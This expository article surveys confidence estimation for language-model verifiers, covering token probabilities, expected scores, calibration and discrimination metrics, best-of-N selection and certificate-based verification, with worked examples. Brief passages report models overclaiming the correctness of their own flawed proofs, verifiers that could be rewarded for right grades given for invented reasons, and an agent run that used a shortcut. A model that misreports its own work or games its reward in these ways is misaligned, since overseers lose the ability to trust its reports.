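# Confidence Estimation in Language Model Verification: Token Probabilities, Repeated Sampling and Verbal Ratings

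## Verifiers, confidence and how a score is tested

Confidence estimation in language model verification means giving a model's judgment a numerical score that tracks how likely the judgment is to be right. A language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. People now use these models to check work as well as produce it, for example by marking exam answers, comparing a summary with its source, choosing between two chatbot replies, or looking for gaps in a mathematical proof. Some of these judgments are wrong, and people want a confidence score because a wrong judgment usually reads as fluently as a right one.

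The *generator* is the model that produces the work, and the *verifier*, which many researchers call a judge or a grader, is the model that checks it. One model can fill both roles. The verifier's output is its *verdict*, which may be a yes or no, a rating, or a choice between two answers. The verifier often writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and this passage is called the *reasoning trace*. *Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025), a survey of the field, divides verifiers by their output. A discriminative verifier returns only a score, from an output layer trained for the purpose. A generative verifier writes text that includes the verdict. Most questions about confidence concern generative verifiers, because they have no single obvious source for the score.

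Suppose the problem is to find the sum of the first 100 odd numbers. The generator's solution lists 1 = 1, 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, identifies these sums as the squares of 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that the answer is 100² = 10,000. The verifier has to return a verdict on this solution and a confidence score.

Suppose a solution correctly gives 10,000 as the sum of a series of odd numbers, but checks only three cases and assumes that the pattern continues. A marker would accept it if only the number mattered, but not if a proof was required. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built the verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* to address this problem, because training a model on final answers alone also rewards correct answers reached through flawed logic. Their verifier gives a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound overall but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has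 a fatal error or a critical gap. The odd-number solution would presumably get 0 despite its correct answer.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, use the 0-to-7 scale of mathematical olympiads and run verifiers in two settings. In one, the verifier gets a reference solution and a marking scheme along with the candidate solution. In the other, it gets only the problem and the candidate solution. The researchers also planted errors by hand in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two annotators gave these solutions exactly the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed among themselves. In experiments like these, a verdict counts as right if it matches a human label or an answer key, and on a fine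 scale the human label is itself somewhat uncertain.

### What a score can be about

A verifier can be confident that a solution is not valid when the answer is correct but the argument is weak. Suppose the verdict on the odd-number solution is "not valid", with a score of 0.95. The score is the estimated probability that a competent marker would reach the same verdict. It does not measure the probability that 10,000 is the correct sum, which is 1, or how much the three checked cases support a claim about a hundred terms, which is only a little.

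*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) deals only with confidence in the verdict. After a model has judged whether a text fits its source document, the method estimates whether that verdict will match a human label.

For a yes-or-no question, a score for the work converts easily into a score for the verdict, but people can forget to do this. A probability of 0.1 that the solution is valid means a confidence of 0.9 in the verdict "not valid". It is therefore a mistake to read the 0.1 as low confidence and send the case to a person as doubtful.

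The probability that a generator assigns to the words of its own answer can also be mistaken for a score on a verdict. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, computes both for multiple-choice questions. The first reflects how probable the text of an answer option is as a continuation of the question. Only the second comes from checking the answer. Phalod gives the chosen option back to the same model, asks whether it is correct, and takes the probability of "True".

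Unlike the other two, argument strength depends on a conclusion that the argument supports or attacks. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024), the prompt that rates an argument therefore takes a parent statement as input. The main claim has no parent, so the researchers wrote a separate prompt for it, which asks for a confidence between 0% and 100% that the statement is "correct, accurate and truthful". Confusingly, they also classify that number as argument strength. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same design, in which a formal rule combines the ratings of supporting and attacking arguments into a verdict on the claim, but it calls the argument ratings "confidence". Because the terms are unreliable in this literature, it is safer to look at the exact question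 in the prompt.

### From logits to scores

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the model's final layer gives every token in the vocabulary a raw number, the *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_T(i) = exp(a_i/T) / sum_j exp(a_j/T)

Here a_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the *sampling temperature*. The software draws the next token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

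If only two tokens matter, "Yes" with a logit of 2 and "No" with a logit of 0, the probability of "Yes" is 0.88 at temperature T = 1, 0.73 at T = 2 and 0.98 at T = 0.5. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, so logits of 12 and 10 would give the same three figures. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) describe the general properties in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the options. As T grows, the probabilities approach an even spread. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top option, unless there is a tie for first place. That limit is *greedy decoding*, where the software always takes the most probable token.

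Mattei and Loureiro also distinguish two uses of temperature that share one formula. Users of a language model set T by hand to control how varied the text is, and this can change the verdicts because a different reasoning trace may lead to a different conclusion. Statisticians fit T to labelled examples after a classifier is trained, without sampling any text, so that its probabilities better match how often it is correct.

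A language model's confidence in a verdict can be scored in three ways, all of which depend on its next-token probabilities. The *token probability* is the softmax value of "Yes" or "No" at the position of the verdict. The *agreement rate* is the share of repeated samples that end in the same verdict. The *verbal rating* is a number that the model writes as text when the prompt asks for one. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, sort the methods for classification tasks into the same three families. Switching from one kind of score to another can take little more than a new prompt. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one prompt that asks for a single word, True or False, and another that asks for only a probability between 0.0 and 1.0.

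### Calibration, discrimination and a worked example

Testing a score requires the score for each verdict and a label that records whether the verdict was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most benchmarks already supply the label, so the test takes little extra work, yet hardly anyone runs it. They looked through the public technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any, though they describe the review as an illustration and not a complete survey.

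*Calibration* is the match between the score and how often the verifier is right at that score. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it as a condition that must hold for every value p between 0 and 1:

P(verdict is right | score = p) = p

Out of 100 verdicts that a calibrated verifier scores at 0.8, 80 should be right. Calibration is a property of a collection of verdicts, so no single verdict can be calibrated or miscalibrated. A verifier that scores every verdict at 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its scores don't help find the 30% that are wrong.

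With finite data there are rarely enough verdicts at any exact score to check the condition, so the usual summary groups neighbouring scores into bins. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap between accuracy and mean score across the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the verdicts:

ECE = sum_m (n_m/N) × |accuracy in bin m − mean score in bin m|

where n_m is the number of verdicts in bin m and N the number overall. Zero is perfect. The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the score p_i and the outcome y_i, where y_i is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

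Brier = (1/N) × sum_i (p_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probability gives the best score on average. A verifier that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25, which is a useful reference point.

*Discrimination* is a different matter: whether right verdicts get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the scores happen to be. The standard measure is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve comes from sliding a cut-off through the scores and plotting the share of right verdicts above it against the share of wrong verdicts above it. The area has a simpler reading. Pick one right and one wrong verdict at random, and the AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

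AUROC = P(s_right > s_wrong) + ½ × P(s_right = s_wrong)

A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that errors tend to get higher scores than correct answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense print the formula without the term for ties. This omission makes little difference when scores rarely coincide, but it matters for verbal ratings, which cluster on a few round numbers.

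Suppose a verifier returns verdicts on ten solutions, each with a score of 0.9, and seven verdicts are right. Accuracy is 0.7 and the mean score is 0.9, so the ECE is 0.2. Each right verdict adds 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.81, so the Brier score is (0.07 + 2.43)/10 = 0.25, the same as for a constant score of 0.5. All 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong verdict are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5.

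If the verdicts stay the same but the seven right ones now get 0.6 and the three wrong ones get 0.5, all 21 pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 1. The scores are still badly miscalibrated, because every verdict at 0.6 is right and every verdict at 0.5 is wrong. The table adds a third possibility, in which all ten verdicts get 0.7.

| Scores for the ten verdicts | ECE, ten bins | ECE, five bins | Brier score | AUROC |
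|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| All 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Right 0.6, wrong 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.187 | 1 |

The two ECE columns differ only in the number of bins. With ten equal bins, 0.5 and 0.6 fall into separate bins and the error is 0.43, more than twice that of the flat 0.9. With five bins, they share one, the mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel, and the error drops to 0.13, below that of the flat 0.9. An ECE is hard to interpret without its binning rule, and a comparison between two papers that bin differently may mean very little.

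Ten verdicts are too few for a real test. A verifier whose true accuracy is 90% would still get seven or fewer out of ten right about 7% of the time.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because it ignores what the numbers mean. That seems too strong. With labelled examples, a user can fix the calibration in the bottom row of the table by rescaling 0.6 and 0.5 towards 1 and 0. Rescaling cannot separate right verdicts from wrong ones if every score is 0.9, because the scores contain no information about which verdicts are wrong. Poor discrimination is therefore a worse fault than poor calibration for a user who wants to catch errors and has some labelled examples.

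The label used to test a score must also match what the score rates, which may be a solution or the verifier's verdict on it. If a verifier gives every valid solution 0.9 and every invalid one 0.1, its AUROC for separating valid from invalid solutions is 1, but its AUROC for separating right from wrong verdicts is undefined because all the verdicts are right. Either measure can be reported as "the AUROC of the verifier's confidence".

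### What people use the scores for

One use of a verifier's score is *best-of-N* selection, where the generator produces N solutions to a problem, the verifier scores each, and the solution with the highest score is selected. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) uses a score from 0 to 1 that software extracts from the verifier's text, and gives a solution the lowest score if the software finds no valid number. Best-of-N requires only that the scores correctly rank solutions to the same problem. An AUROC over a mixed set of problems can overstate how well a verifier does this, because giving easy problems high scores and hard ones low scores makes the overall ranking look good even if the verifier cannot tell apart two attempts at the same hard problem.

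Best-of-N also relies entirely on the single highest score. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, tested it with a small discriminative verifier on problems from AIME 2025, a competition with numerical answers. A single solution from their generator was right 51.9% of the time. Choosing the top-scored of 32 solutions raised this to 60.8%, but a majority vote over the 32 final answers reached 66.6% without a verifier. Best-of-N fails if one wrong solution gets the highest score, and more samples give more chances for this to happen. Adding up the verifier's scores for each distinct answer and choosing the answer with the largest total did better, at 68.8%. In such a weighted vote, the size of the scores matters as well as their order. Two solutions that share a wrong answer and score 0.5 each outvote a right one at 0.9,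 but would lose to it if they scored 0.1 each.

Scores also serve as rewards in training. Shao and colleagues trained their proof generator on their verifier's grades, with a weight of 0.76 on the grade of the proof and 0.24 on the generator's assessment of its own proof, so a false claim of correctness lowers the reward. They had found that a generator asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to label it correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

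The verifier's training reward was 1 minus the distance between its grade and the expert's, so it could receive the full reward for giving a bad proof the right low grade for invented reasons. Shao and colleagues added another model to check whether the faults in the verifier's report were real. The average quality score of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grades stayed the same. The checking model supplied both the training signal and the quality scores, so the real gain may be somewhat smaller. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a correct grade as evidence that the verifier checked the proof properly.

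*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports an automatic grader whose average grades for 14 models correlated with human grades at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The paper still recommends using it alongside human checking where individual results matter. Strong correlations between averages can hide errors in the grades of individual proofs, because those errors can cancel out when averaged.

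A confidence score lets people focus their checking on the verdicts most likely to be wrong. Qi and colleagues at the job site Indeed tested this on a verifier that checked details in generated text against job postings and similar documents. Its verdicts were right 83.7% of the time. Flagging the least certain 22.9% for review caught 87.7% of the errors, and the remaining verdicts were 97.1% accurate. Their score uses features of the reasoning trace, such as whether the steps agree with the final verdict, because the model they used doesn't provide token probabilities when it reasons.

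A confidence score that ranks cases well is enough to choose the least certain fifth for human review, but guaranteeing that the rest are right at some stated rate requires a threshold with a known error rate. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) aim to provide such a guarantee. The user sets a level of agreement with human judges, a cheaper model handles the cases where its confidence is high enough, and the others go to a stronger model. On a subset of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement, their system guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the cases.

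## Confidence from token probabilities

Applying a threshold requires a number for every verdict, and the easiest source is the next-token probabilities, which the model computes anyway. Researchers take at least four quantities from these probabilities and often call all of them "confidence". When a prompt asks whether an answer is correct, the probability of "yes" estimates the chance that the answer is correct, while the probability of the verdict token estimates the chance that the verdict is correct. The probability of a whole answer text and the average rating don't estimate a chance of being correct, though both can help to rank answers.

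### The probability of a whole text

The probability of a full answer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × ... × p(y_n | x, y_1, ..., y_(n−1))

Here x is the question and y_1 to y_n are the tokens of the answer. Almost every factor is below 1, so long answers get tiny probabilities whether or not they are right. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token answer scores 0.36 and a 200-token answer scores 0.00004. The length-normalised form takes the n-th root of the product, which is the same as averaging the logarithms:

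exp( (1/n) × sum_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, ..., y_(t−1)) )

Both answers then score 0.95.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested a more refined product of token confidences on long answers to science and mathematics questions. For each token, the method separates likely alternatives that would keep the meaning from those that would contradict it, then multiplies the resulting confidences across the answer. Average answer length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest dataset to 2,403 on the hardest, and the scores fell to nearly zero for both right and wrong answers. Even if every token had a confidence of 0.99, the product would be about 0.06 over 286 tokens and about three in a hundred billion over 2,403.

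Normalising for length can also hide one doubtful token among many easy ones. Suppose 19 tokens of a 20-token solution each have a probability of 0.99, and the digit that decides the answer has a probability of 0.01. The product is 0.008, the length-normalised score is 0.79 and the plain average of the 20 probabilities is 0.94. *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the plain average to measure a chatbot's confidence in its reply. For six small chat models, the average was between 0.78 and 0.95, and it differed by only 0.014 on average between two quite different sets of questions. Most tokens in fluent text are easy to predict, and the plain average probably measures that more than anything else.

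The probability of a text also depends on its wording. "10,000", "ten thousand" and "100²" are the same answer to the odd-number problem, but the model divides its probability among them.

### "Yes" and the verdict token

The probability of "yes" avoids the problem of wording, because the software reads it at one position after a direct question. Phalod's check of a model's own answer was of this kind. Kadavath and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 under the name *P(True)*. In the version that Müller and colleagues tested, the model chooses between (A) True and (B) False, and the score comes from the probabilities of the two labels. Models usually leave some probability on other tokens, so it is common to normalise:

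P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If a model is asked whether its own answer is correct, with A for yes and B for no, and it puts a probability of 0.60 on A, 0.15 on B and 0.25 on other tokens, the normalised score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8. Any verifier can use the same question to judge another model's work. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) turned this into a training method, in which a verifier learns to give its verdict by ordinary next-token prediction.

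The probability of the verdict token is the probability the verifier assigned to the verdict it gave. In a yes-or-no task, this is the larger of the two normalised values. With more options, it is harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues measured it for six general-purpose models that judged chatbot replies. It averaged 0.65 when the models graded a single reply from 0 to 9, and 0.80 when they chose between "1", "2" and "Tie". The researchers conclude that grading is the more uncertain task, but the scale may explain part of the difference. Probability can be spread more widely over ten options than over three, and a verifier that splits its probability between 7 and 8 has little uncertainty about the quality of the reply.

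High confidence did not indicate a good verifier either. In the grading task, GPT-4o's confidence averaged 0.42, while that of the much weaker Llama-2-70B averaged 0.95. Llama-2-70B was grading a smaller model from its own family and gave it 7.9 out of 9, while the six verifiers together averaged 6.5.

### The expected score

If the verdict is a rating, the software can average over all the ratings the verifier might have given:

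expected score = sum_r r × p(r)

G-Eval, a 2023 method for rating generated text with GPT-4, is an early example. Suppose a verifier rates two solutions from 1 to 5 and puts all its probability on 3, 4 and 5.

| | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely rating | Verdict-token probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Solution B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.6 | 3.8 |

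A verifier that reports its most likely rating gives both solutions a 4, so they tie. A has the higher expected score. If the verifier sampled one rating for each solution, A would win 51% of the time, B would win 12% and the rest would be ties. The verdict-token probability is higher for B, the worse solution, because it measures only how concentrated the ratings are.

An expected score is an average position on a scale whose steps do not correspond to fixed probabilities, so 4.3 out of 5 does not mean an 86% chance that the solution is correct. The average also does not show how widely the verifier's probability is spread across the scores. A verifier that puts all its probability on 4 and one that splits it evenly between 3 and 5 both produce an expected score of 4. Reading an expected score as a chance of being correct requires comparing scores with labelled examples.

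### Does averaging the ratings help?

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, point out that G-Eval and several later methods used the average rating without checking it against the most likely one. They compared the two using four verifiers on pairs of replies in which people had already marked the better one, 2,985 from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench. The verifiers rated replies from 1 to 9 or compared them directly, with and without writing a short explanation first. A correct choice earned one point and a tie earned half.

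The average rating did better than the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table shows the percentage accuracy on RewardBench when the verifier rated each reply separately.

| Verifier | Most likely rating, with trace | Average, with trace | Most likely rating, no trace | Average, no trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
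| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from breaking ties. Without a trace, GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the average was higher for the better reply 72% of the time. A tie already counts as half correct, so the average should add 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 percentage points, compared with an actual gain of 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 points, compared with an actual gain of 7.1. Where the most likely ratings differed, the two methods were about equally accurate.

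The traces made the average less useful because they narrowed the distribution. With the scale rescaled to 0–1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings was 0.103 without a trace and 0.039 with one. When nearly all the probability is on one rating, the average and the most likely rating are almost equal.

This is weak evidence against reasoning in general. The explanations were brief, Wang and colleagues tried one prompt per setting, and the labels record which reply people preferred. The small models also needed the trace to choose directly between two replies. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, well below chance.

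### LLM-as-a-Verifier

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, apply the expected score to the recorded runs of AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools. Their main test is Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer terminal. The verifier reads the task and two recorded runs, analyses both, and then scores each for correctness from 1 to 20, where 10 is borderline. Letters stand for the 20 levels so that the software can read the probability of each level at a single position. The score of a run τ on a task x is

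R(x, τ) = (1/(C × K)) × sum_c sum_k sum_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) × φ(v_g)

The inner sum is the expected score over G levels, where v_g is the token for a level and φ(v_g) is its numerical value. The outer sums average over K repetitions, which reduces random variation between traces, and over C criteria. The three criteria for code were whether the run met the task's requirements, whether the output had the right format, and whether the logs were free of errors.

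To compare two runs, the method rescales R to lie between 0 and 1 and applies a logistic function:

P(run i is better than run j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_i − R_j)))

This formula can rank solutions, but its values can't be used as probabilities. R_i − R_j lies between −1 and 1, so the result lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Even a perfect run compared with a worthless one gets only 0.73. Solutions A and B from the table above would get 0.53. Wang and colleagues convert expected scores into preferences with a different rule, which divides the difference by a measure of spread. Their rule gives A and B about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both rules rank A above B, but neither number is based on how often such preferences turn out to be right.

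With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier, the expected score was higher for the successful run than for the failed one in 74.7% of comparisons with one repetition and 77.5% with 16, and it never produced a tie. An ordinary judge that reports one whole-number rating tied in 26.7% of comparisons with one repetition and in 5.5% when Kwok and colleagues averaged 16. Combining the three criteria ranked the successful run higher in 78.3% of comparisons, against 75.2% to 76.4% for any single criterion. The test used 200 recorded runs, so differences of two or three percentage points are fairly uncertain.

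The researchers report that one repetition of the expected score matches the ordinary judge averaged over 16. This result is less favourable to the expected score than it looks, because they count ties between a successful and a failed run as misses, although a random choice between the two would be right half the time. If the averaged judge is at about 74.7%, half credit for its 5.5% of ties raises it to roughly 77.5%, level with the expected score at 16 repetitions. The main advantage of the expected score may then be that it needs fewer repetitions. Wang and colleagues gave half credit for ties from the start, so this objection does not apply to their gains.

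#### What "granularity 1" means

Kwok and colleagues also report that accuracy rises from 73.1% at a granularity of G = 1 to 77.5% at G = 20, and they present this as a benefit of finer scales. They do not define G = 1, but elsewhere they describe G as the number of token logits that the software extracts, so G = 1 most likely means keeping only the most probable of the 20 levels, as an ordinary judge does. It could also mean the raw probability of one chosen token, which would be close to P(True). It cannot mean a scale with one level, because every run would then have the same normalised expected score and every comparison would tie, which is inconsistent with an accuracy of 73.1%.

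The 4.4-point rise is probably the difference between using the average rating and using the most likely one, in which case it does not show that 20 levels are better than five. There is some evidence against very fine scales. When Wang and colleagues went from 9 levels to 99, the average rating's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 88.0% to 86.7% for GPT-4o and stayed at 79.3% for Llama.

#### One pair of runs, scored a hundred times

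LLM-as-a-Verifier gives its clearest comparison of scales on a single task, query-optimize, in which an agent must write a faster version of a slow database query that produces the same output. In the successful run, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In the failed run, the agent gave up on the original query, copied the database, added indexes to the copy and got its reference output from the copy. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini score the two runs as a pair 100 times.

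| Score | Successful run higher | Tie | Failed run higher | Accuracy with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely rating, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56% |
| Expected score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69% |
| Expected score, 1 to 20 | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77% |

The expected score removed all 88 ties but got 31 of the 100 rankings wrong. It still improves best-of-N selection, from 56% to 69% correct, because the system has to pick an answer even when scores tie. It is worse for a user who can send undecided cases to a person, because the ordinary judge made no errors in the 12 cases it decided, and a tie was a useful warning in the other 88. To get a similar warning from the expected score, a user would have to set a minimum gap between the two scores and test it on labelled data.

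The 20-level scale did better than the five-level scale here, but this was only one pair of runs, which the researchers picked as an illustration. In their excerpt from Gemini's reasoning, the verifier identifies the copied database and concludes that the agent had not properly checked its query. Although the verifier had found the decisive fault, its most likely rating was still the same for both runs most of the time.

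#### Gains in best-of-N

Kwok and colleagues then used the method, with 20 levels, eight repetitions and three criteria, to choose among several attempts at each task. The ceiling in the table is the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt.

| Benchmark | Attempts per task | Average single attempt | Chosen attempt | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
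| SWE-Bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The verifier closed 38% of the gap to the ceiling on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The three attempts on SWE-Bench Verified came from three different models. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 76.8% alone, and choosing with the verifier was only 1.4 points better than always using it. On MedAgentBench, where agents work with simulated patient records, using the verifier to choose among five attempts raised the score from 70.2% to 73.3%.

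The gains were larger in mathematics. On AIME competition problems, a single attempt was right 71.5% of the time. Selection with an ordinary judge reached 83.3%, an earlier method that compares attempts in pairs reached 86.0%, and the expected score reached 90.0%. On the harder HMMT competition, the expected score and the earlier pairwise method both reached 73.3%, but the expected score used fewer comparisons.

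### A score keeps no record of the check

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* that a score like this ranks runs without recording what the verifier checked. They ran LLM-as-a-Verifier on 180 recorded runs from 36 Terminal-Bench tasks that had both passing and failing attempts, and 139 of the 180 scores lay between 0.45 and 0.55. The median gap in score between the best and second-best runs was 0.049, and in 14 of the 36 tasks it was below 0.02.

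The clustering may be less of a problem than it looks. If these scores are averages of the logistic preferences, the formula limits them to between 0.27 and 0.73. A preference of 0.55 corresponds to a difference of 0.2 in R, or almost four points on the 20-point scale. Stretching the scores would spread them out without changing any choices, so the narrow gaps matter only if the order is often wrong.

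The objection about records is stronger, because a verifier that reads a transcript can judge only what the agent wrote down, and nobody can tell afterwards from a score of 0.52 which requirement the verifier examined. Sun and colleagues replace the score with a certificate. One model call breaks the agent's work into claims, and another derives the required checks from the task description without seeing the agent's account. Further calls propose procedures, run them in a copy of the agent's final environment and review the evidence. A fixed program then turns the results into one of five verdicts, from "verified" to "refuted". In one case, a program for computing eigenvalues had passed the official tests, but the system tried 4,083 inputs until it found one on which the program failed. It saved that input with the verdict so that anyone can repeat the check.

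With GPT-5.6-luna behind both methods, the certificates led to a successful run in 30 of the 36 tasks and LLM-as-a-Verifier in 24. This comparison does not test token probabilities, because LLM-as-a-Verifier ran with text scoring, which uses the rating the model writes and discards the distribution. For the version with token probabilities, Sun and colleagues quote a published result from a different model on the same runs. It works out at about 28 of 36, about two tasks fewer than the certificates.

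Their scoring method also favors the certificates. A task counts as solved if a successful run is among the top-ranked candidates, and runs with equal certificates stay tied. A method with only a few possible verdicts will leave more runs tied for first place, which gives it more chances to be credited. Certificates can also be wrong. In two of the six tasks the system missed, it had marked a failed run as verified. The checks also slow the work down. When Sun and colleagues ran the same system alongside a working agent, the work took about ten times as long.

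### Why the probabilities pile up near 1

Many verifiers write a reasoning trace first, and this changes what the probability of the verdict token means. The probability that the model gives a verdict v to a question x is an average over all the traces z it might write:

P(v | x) = sum_z P(z | x) × P(v | x, z)

The software reads P(v | x, z) at the end of a single trace. If that trace has concluded that three checked cases do not prove a claim about a hundred terms, "not valid" is almost the only sensible continuation. Suppose a verifier has a 70% chance of writing a trace that leads to "not valid" and a 30% chance of writing one that leads to "valid", and each trace gives its own conclusion a probability of 0.99. Any single run then gives a confidence of 0.99, but the probability of "not valid" across all traces is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. The verifier's uncertainty is now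 in which trace it writes, and the verdict token's probability does not measure that.

Structured output can also raise token probabilities, because the software allows only tokens that fit a required format, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.020 and "No" 0.001, and would begin with some other word 98% of the time. After the restriction, "Yes" has a probability of 0.95. Where the format permits only one token, such as a closing bracket, that token gets a probability of exactly 1, which raises the average over the whole output. Some software reports the probabilities from before the restriction, so users need to know which they are getting.

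The evidence that verdict probabilities saturate after a reasoning trace is fairly consistent. Xie and colleagues found that verdict-token probabilities rose in every experiment where the verifier explained itself first. They also built a test of 220 comparisons from material on the 2024 Olympics and had the general-purpose verifiers reason before the verdict. Eleven of the 12 verifiers had a mean verdict probability of 0.965 or more, but their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, were only 0.52 to 0.68. The other verifier, PandaLM, was trained to give its verdict before the explanation and had a mean verdict probability of 0.71.

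Saturation can also occur without a reasoning trace. Müller and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and read the probability of that letter. Models that had only been pre-trained spread their probability over the options. After instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, many put nearly all of it on one letter, although Mistral's models largely did not. Among models trained to reason at length, a long trace didn't always produce saturation. The probabilities collapsed onto one option in gpt-oss and Magistral, apparently because these models settle on an answer early in the trace. They stayed spread out in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which compared several options in their traces. The researchers used structured output in all these tests, so they could not determine how much it contributed to saturation.

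P(True) had the same problem. Many models gave their own answers scores close to 1, with few intermediate scores, and Müller and colleagues found no meaningful relation between the scores and correctness. Kwok and colleagues report a similar problem with TOPReward, which uses the probability of "true" to measure a robot's progress on a task. Its score reached 1.0 almost immediately. The correlation between its scores and the order of the steps was 0.57, compared with 0.97 for the expected score with a model from the same Qwen 3.6 family. The expected score also used five repetitions, so the wider scale may not explain the whole difference.

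Müller and colleagues argue that recalibration cannot fix saturated scores because the information is lost. That is true if the scores are identical, but a plot with wide bins cannot show whether they are. With two options, a probability of 0.99 corresponds to a logit gap of 4.6, and 0.9999 to a gap of 9.2. Both fall in the top bin and print as "high", but such scores may still rank right verdicts above wrong ones. Before discarding the scores, it is worth computing the AUROC on their unrounded values or on the logits.

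### Models that do not return probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the logits directly, but users of a commercial service get only what the provider chooses to return. According to Kwok and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 return only text, while Gemini 2.5 Flash returns up to 20 of the most probable tokens at each scoring position, which matches the 20 levels of their scale. Xie and colleagues had already left Claude models out of their study because token probabilities weren't available. Some services return probabilities only in certain modes. Qi and colleagues, for example, found that one model's probabilities weren't available when it reasoned.

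Kwok and colleagues propose a two-stage workaround. GPT-5.5 first compares the two runs in writing and rates each from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash then reads the task, both runs and GPT-5.5's reasoning, and the software computes an expected score from Gemini's probabilities on the 20-level scale. These probabilities reflect Gemini's assessment of the runs after reading GPT-5.5's reasoning, so they do not measure GPT-5.5's own uncertainty.

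With one repetition, the two-stage method ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own ratings. Kwok and colleagues count this as a gain of 5.2 points, but they again treat ties as misses, and GPT-5.5's own ratings tied on 10.9% of the pairs. In the fourth column of the table, those ties count as half correct.

| Repetitions | GPT-5.5 alone | Ties, GPT-5.5 alone | GPT-5.5 alone, ties as half | GPT-5.5, then Gemini |
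|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 10.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 7.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 5.0% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

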